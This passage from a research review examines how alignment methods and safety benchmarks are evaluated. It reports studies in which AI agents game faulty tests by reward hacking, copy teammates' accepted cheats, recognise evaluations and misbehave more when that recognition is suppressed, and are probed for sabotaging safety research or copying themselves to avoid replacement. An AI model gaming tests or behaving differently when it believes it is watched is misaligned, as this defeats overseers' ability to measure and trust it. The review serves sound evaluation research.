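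| Tran and Kiela | Cap on thinking tokens | One long chain of reasoning | Usually equal or worse |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated running time | Vote over ten answers | 1.3 to 2.7 points better |
| Yang and colleagues | Number of answers | Vote over 16 answers | Slightly worse on easier problems, mixed on the hardest |
| He and colleagues | Tokens written | Vote and pass@n | No gain with shared facts, large gain with split facts |

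For ordinary questions with a checkable answer, the sensible default is to use one model, with either a vote among its sampled answers or a longer chain of reasoning. A developer who wants to try a group of models should start with mixture-of-agents or a short debate, and test it against that default on new questions.

### Whether debate makes answers safer

Voting may not improve safety, because a model may give harmful answers consistently. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had three different small models discuss harmful requests over three rounds. They compared this with self-revision, where a model rereads its own answer, and with self-critique, where it also follows written principles as in Constitutional AI. The table gives the percentage of responses that LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, and CoSafe hides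 them in dialogue. The two figures in each cell are for two different trios of models.

| Method | HarmBench | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7 / 44.4 | 7.4 / 8.1 |
| Self-revision | 32.9 / 37.0 | 7.0 / 7.9 |
| Plain debate | 28.8 / 34.7 | 6.5 / 6.8 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 / 28.9 | 4.5 / 5.8 |
| Self-critique with principles | 15.4 / 8.3 | 8.1 / 11.2 |
| Debate with a questioner and text memory | 15.2 / 6.4 | 3.1 / 3.4 |

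On HarmBench, debate did clearly worse than self-critique until the debaters had a memory. After each debate that produced an unsafe response, another model wrote down what had gone wrong, and the debaters could look up these lessons later. Asad and colleagues also ran self-critique for extra rounds, until it had written about as many tokens as debate, and report that debate still did better. That advantage probably depends on the memory, since debate without memory was so far behind on HarmBench.

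The memory gives the debaters an advantage unrelated to debate. LlamaGuard selected which responses needed a lesson and also scored the final results, so the debaters had feedback from the classifier used to evaluate them, while the self-critique model had only fixed principles. A fair baseline would give one model the same memory and count the tokens used by the questioner, the classifier and the lesson writer.

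Picking the best of several answers is also a stronger baseline than Asad and colleagues suggest. For the second trio, a perfect filter choosing among five independent answers would have left 29.7% of HarmBench requests without a safe answer, close to the 28.9% for debate with a questioner. They call the 29.7% optimistic because a request counts as safe if any one of its five answers is safe. But a developer can run a safety classifier over five drafts, and even an imperfect one would be a realistic baseline that takes little compute.

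Yang and colleagues found that, under jailbreaks, debate between copies of one model produced harmful answers more often than a single reply did, but less often than self-refinement. When the debating models came from different families, the rate of harmful answers fell over the rounds of debate. Yang and colleagues suggest that identical copies adopt one another's unsafe but helpful answers, while mixed groups adopt the safe ones. The mixed trios in RedDebate fit this pattern. The instructions may also matter, since the RedDebate agents reflected on the safety of each answer and Yang and colleagues did not mention safety to theirs. Even in RedDebate, some models that first answered cautiously gave an unsafe answer after the others questioned them.

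### Whose verdict survives a moral debate

Even at equal compute, it is hard to say whether a group of models does better than one model when there is no agreed right answer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes, for up to four rounds. They took the disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts that divided commenters most.

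When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. It initially disagreed with Claude on 33.9% of the disputes, and in those cases Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 9%. GPT-4.1 was also the model most likely to clear the person asking of blame, which it did in 79% of its first verdicts when debating Claude and 85% when debating Gemini. The outcome of a debate therefore depended heavily on which model was less likely to change its verdict.

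When the models took turns, so that later speakers saw the earlier verdicts, GPT-4.1 became one of the two most conforming models. To separate stubbornness from conformity, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a model in which each possible verdict gets a score:

score = usual preference + effect of the dispute + α · s + γ · n.

Here s is 1 if the model gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of times other models have given it. Alpha measures stubbornness and gamma measures conformity. If gamma is 1, each extra vote for a verdict multiplies the model's odds of choosing it by about 2.7. In turn-taking debates, votes from earlier rounds and from the current round have separate gammas.

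The models' explanations also appealed to more similar values when a debate ended in agreement. The models may have persuaded each other, or they may have adjusted their reasons to fit the new verdict. Either way, agreement is a poor measure of success on moral questions. A comparison should report each model's verdicts before and after the debate and run every speaking order, just as a judge should see answers in both orders.

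### When cheating spreads

A model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

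Rejecting cheats only partly kept other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw the cheats went on to cheat. The record may lead agents to cheat partly by making cheating seem permitted and partly by showing them code that passes. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no accepted labels, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. The habit did not always last, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

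Agents on teams whose record started empty cheated more than agents working alone, but Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it, so being on a team was not the whole cause. As with token budgets, the single agent needs everything the group had except the interaction.

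Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that alignment training may explain part of the difference, but the models differ in many other ways, and Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. To learn whether a training method protects a model in groups, a developer would have to train the same starting model two ways and test both versions alone, alone with a teammate's cheat in the prompt, and in a working team.

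## What the scores can show about a model's values

A score describes a model's behaviour under the conditions of the test. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated when it worked alone but usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, so a developer who tested it only on its own would have thought it fairly honest. Concluding that method A aligns models better because it scored higher therefore requires further assumptions, which can fail even when the judge is unbiased and the error bars are correct.

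### Whether the test measures what it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing a test is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of harmlessness, were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their test was valid.

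Many tests of values are questionnaires, which describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. One question casts the model as a babysitter who can either keep the child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that such answers are poor evidence of how the same model behaves as an agent, when software called a scaffold gives it tools, memory and a goal to pursue.

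We can infer safe conduct from safe answers only if the answers carry over to a model working through a scaffold, and to situations beyond the ones described. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the scaffold. An agent reads a stream of messages and files instead of a summary that highlights the moral issue. In their example, a model answering a questionnaire reads that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. An agent would have to work this out from an email that arrives among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. An agent also comes up with its own actions instead of picking from a list, reacts to their results over many steps, and reasons with the help of planning prompts and stored notes.

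The argument also applies to training, because RLHF, Constitutional AI and DPO usually reinforce one short text answer over another, and the behaviour they teach may not carry over to agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a related pattern in several benchmarks, where agents recognised that an action was unsafe but took it anyway.

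Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question still open. Much of that evidence also shows only that agents behave worse than chat models, but comparing training methods only requires that their ranking be the same for both. If every method scores 20 points lower with agents, questionnaire scores still show which method is best. They can be misleading if a method improves only chat answers, as RLHF did in the experiment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite.

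Tests of different behaviours often rank models differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three agent-safety benchmarks. Two of these were R-Judge, in which models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out harmful tasks themselves. Models' rankings for recognising harmless records on R-Judge were almost unrelated to their safety rankings on AgentHarm (rank correlation 0.02). Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm and last on that R-Judge measure. R-Judge's headline score is also easy to game, because a model that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

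Scores on tests of similar behaviour correlated much more strongly. After adjusting for general ability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, although the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

The choice of test would matter less if models that behaved well in one area also behaved well in others. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found that this tended to be true of 24 models tested on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, human oversight and other subjects. But one team wrote the scoring rules and one model, Claude Opus 4.5, was the main judge, so a shared style of testing could explain part of the pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight existing benchmarks across 134 models and found less consistency between tests. A single common factor explained 47% of the variation,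 and three explained 77%. One of the three was how strictly models refused requests, with tests of harmful requests at one end and a test of wrongful refusals at the other.

All of these studies compare finished models from many developers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of fine-tuning itself in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, and their conclusions about safety changed with the benchmark and the evaluator. Some fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers, which automated judges scored unreliably. Researchers can therefore better support a claim about the behaviour they tested, such as refusing harmful tasks as an agent, than a claim that alignment improved.

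### Ability mistaken for values

A model can also score higher on a safety test because it knows more or reasons better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how much this explained safety scores at the time. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as progress on safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread, then took a weighted sum:

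ability of model i = w₁ · zᵢ₁ + w₂ · zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂ · zᵢ₁₂.

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most across models. That combination accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.

They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, it is

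ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) ),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

| Test, scored so that higher is safer | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, knowledge of everyday morals | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, resistance to common misconceptions | 0.81 |
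| MT-Bench, quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena, users' votes | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI, conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with ability as strongly as pairs of ability benchmarks correlated with each other, which was 0.68 on average. More able models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure ability and tests of behaviour may not, but they advise checking each test instead of relying on that distinction.

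A test whose scores correlate highly with ability can still be useful for comparing training methods, because most differences in ability disappear when both methods start from the same model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true. Across language models it correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, but it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Differences in ability can still affect the comparison if one method also teaches facts or reasoning, for instance through millions of extra tokens of documents. Ability tests before and after training can show whether that happened.

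Later studies mostly tested behaviour and found a much weaker link with ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and safe behaviour. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 39% of the variation in how well models identified the intended task was independent of ability. This held for both tasks where ability varied, though the evidence was weaker for one.

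Wang and colleagues measured ability with two knowledge exams. Scores on these exams correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they enlarged the set to about 40 models, the correlation became −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. These shifts are within the margin of error, so the study doesn't establish how ability relates to either kind of safety, though it does show that good exam results are a poor substitute for testing behaviour.

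Low ability can also look like good values. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score as safer than a competent one that is equally willing to do harm. A training method that makes a model worse at using tools would appear to make it safer. Counting refusals and failed attempts separately would reveal this.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and current models can often tell the two apart. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked 12 models which came from tests. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three developers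 of closed models, the newest model scored highest in its family. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results show that models can recognise tests, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute gave models chances to sabotage safety research and counted how often they raised, unprompted, the possibility that they were being tested (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. But when asked directly, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling the sabotage tests from real use, so fewer mentions don't necessarily mean that a model is worse at recognizing tests.

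*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six open models. In each model, the internal activity of at least one layer distinguished test prompts from real ones, but at least 93.9% of the model's answers gave no sign that it had recognized a test. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

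There is less evidence on how much recognition changes scores. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that recognition can also have the opposite effect, since a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake. Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Heidari and colleagues cite one 2026 paper titled *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* and another titled *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*.

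If two models recognize tests equally often, this does little harm to a comparison of their scores, but training can change how often a model recognizes them. In the smaller of two Olmo 3 models, Heidari and colleagues found signs of recognition in 0.5% of answers before SFT and 3.7% after it. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes two versions of the larger model that had the same training data and differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned tests roughly twice as often, and the post cites research that found such mentions are associated with inflated safety scores. Training on cases like those in a test can raise the score without improving much else, and it might also teach a model what tests look like.

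To see how this biases a comparison, let r be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test. Then

measured misbehaviour = r · (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) · (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose methods A and B both produce models that misbehave in 2% of the runs they recognise as tests and 20% of the rest. If A's model recognises 20% of test runs as tests and B's recognises 60%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 16.4% and 9.2%. B's model looks nearly twice as safe, though the two would misbehave equally often in real use.

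Developers should therefore measure how often models trained with each method recognize tests, by counting mentions and by asking each model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Discarding the runs that mention a test isn't enough, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. More realistic tests help up to a point. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the Petri audit tool to imitate a real coding assistant, and on ordinary tasks models could barely distinguish the result from real use. They could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios, perhaps because those tasks were unusual. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

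### Whose values the score reflects

Even a valid test of a model that suspects nothing needs a standard of good behaviour, and people disagree about the standard. Suppose one group of raters approves of 80% of method A's answers and 55% of method B's, while a second group approves of 40% and 60%. If s is the share of raters from the first group, A has the higher overall score when

80s + 40(1 − s) > 55s + 60(1 − s), or s > 0.44.

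A panel with 60% of its members from the first group would prefer A by 64 to 57, while one with 30% would prefer B by 58.5 to 52. Neither panel is mistaken, and adding more raters in the same proportions would only make each result more certain. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) warns that the selection and demographic make-up of raters can favour some perspectives without anyone noticing.

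The problem is smaller where nearly everyone agrees. When Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations on a five-point scale, the typical spread in ratings was 0.33 points for clear failures and 1.01 for borderline cases. A single score is reasonable for conduct such as blackmail, but much less reasonable for a political question or a disputed refusal. The raters were all AI specialists recruited through one company, so the study can't show how much groups in the wider population disagree.

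An average can also hide a split within a panel. Ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 have the same mean as five ratings of 3, but the first panel disagrees sharply about the model. A report should give each group's results with its own margin of error. With 200 independent comparisons per group, that margin is about 7 percentage points for a win rate near 50%, so a study large enough to rank two methods overall may be too small to rank them for each group.

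If the groups then prefer different methods, the developer has to decide whether to favour the majority, protect the group that would be worst served, or let users choose between versions, because more data won't settle the choice. The developer should state that decision alongside the scores.

### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

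(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and even at that rate a service with a million conversations a day would have about 100 failures daily.

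Comparing two methods on rare failures is just as demanding. If A has no failures in 300 trials and B has three, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). If A has none, B would need at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 60%, the 1% bound after 300 apparently clean trials becomes about 1.7%. Repeated runs of one scenario don't count as separate trials. A model that behaves perfectly in every run of 12 randomly sampled scenarios could still misbehave in up to 22% of the situations they represent.

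Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They add that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it, or when some other trigger appears. Running the same tests more times would not expose such a model, even if it lowered the upper bound on the rate of sabotage.

An auditor can find failures more efficiently by trying thousands of unusual prompts and pursuing the promising ones than by waiting for failures to turn up at random. But the failure rate from such a search doesn't estimate the rate in real use, so a developer needs random sampling as well. Few tests search widely. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% covered only known risks with predetermined triggers.

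The harm from a failure also depends on how often the situation arises and how bad the result is. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in a collection of real chats. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. By this calculation, it would fail to refuse a self-harm request in about 1 in 90,000 conversations and a hateful request in about 1 in 15,000. Accounting for severity would require another weight, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones.

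### What each claim would need

Claims about more capable models are the hardest to support, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A method's advantage can reverse as models get larger, as SimPO's rank on mathematics did between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Newer models are also better at recognising tests, and their work is harder to check, so the same tests become less informative as models become able to do more harm. Debate training is meant to help with work that people can't check, but the best evidence for it comes from mathematics problems with known answers.

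In the table, each claim needs its own evidence in addition to the evidence for the first two.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| A's model scored higher on this test | The same prompts, judge and session for both models, with an interval on the difference |
| Method A does better on this test | Several training runs per method, equal tuning, and prompts that played no part in choosing the settings |
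| A improves the quality the test is named after | Agreement between differently built tests of that quality, with ability tests that rule out a gain or loss in skill as the cause |
| A makes agents behave better | Tests with tools, long tasks and more than one scaffold, in situations unlike the training data |
| A's model will behave better in real use | Similar rates of test recognition for both methods, and monitoring of real sessions after release |
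| People will find A's model better aligned | Ratings from named populations, with a separate result for each group |
| A's model fails seriously less than once in 10,000 uses | About 30,000 independent clean trials that resemble real use, a grader that rarely misses a failure, and a separate search for triggers |
| A's advantage will last as models become more capable | An advantage that holds across several sizes and generations, correct predictions made before each new model, and success on tasks the judge can't check but someone else can; even then, the claim is an extrapolation |
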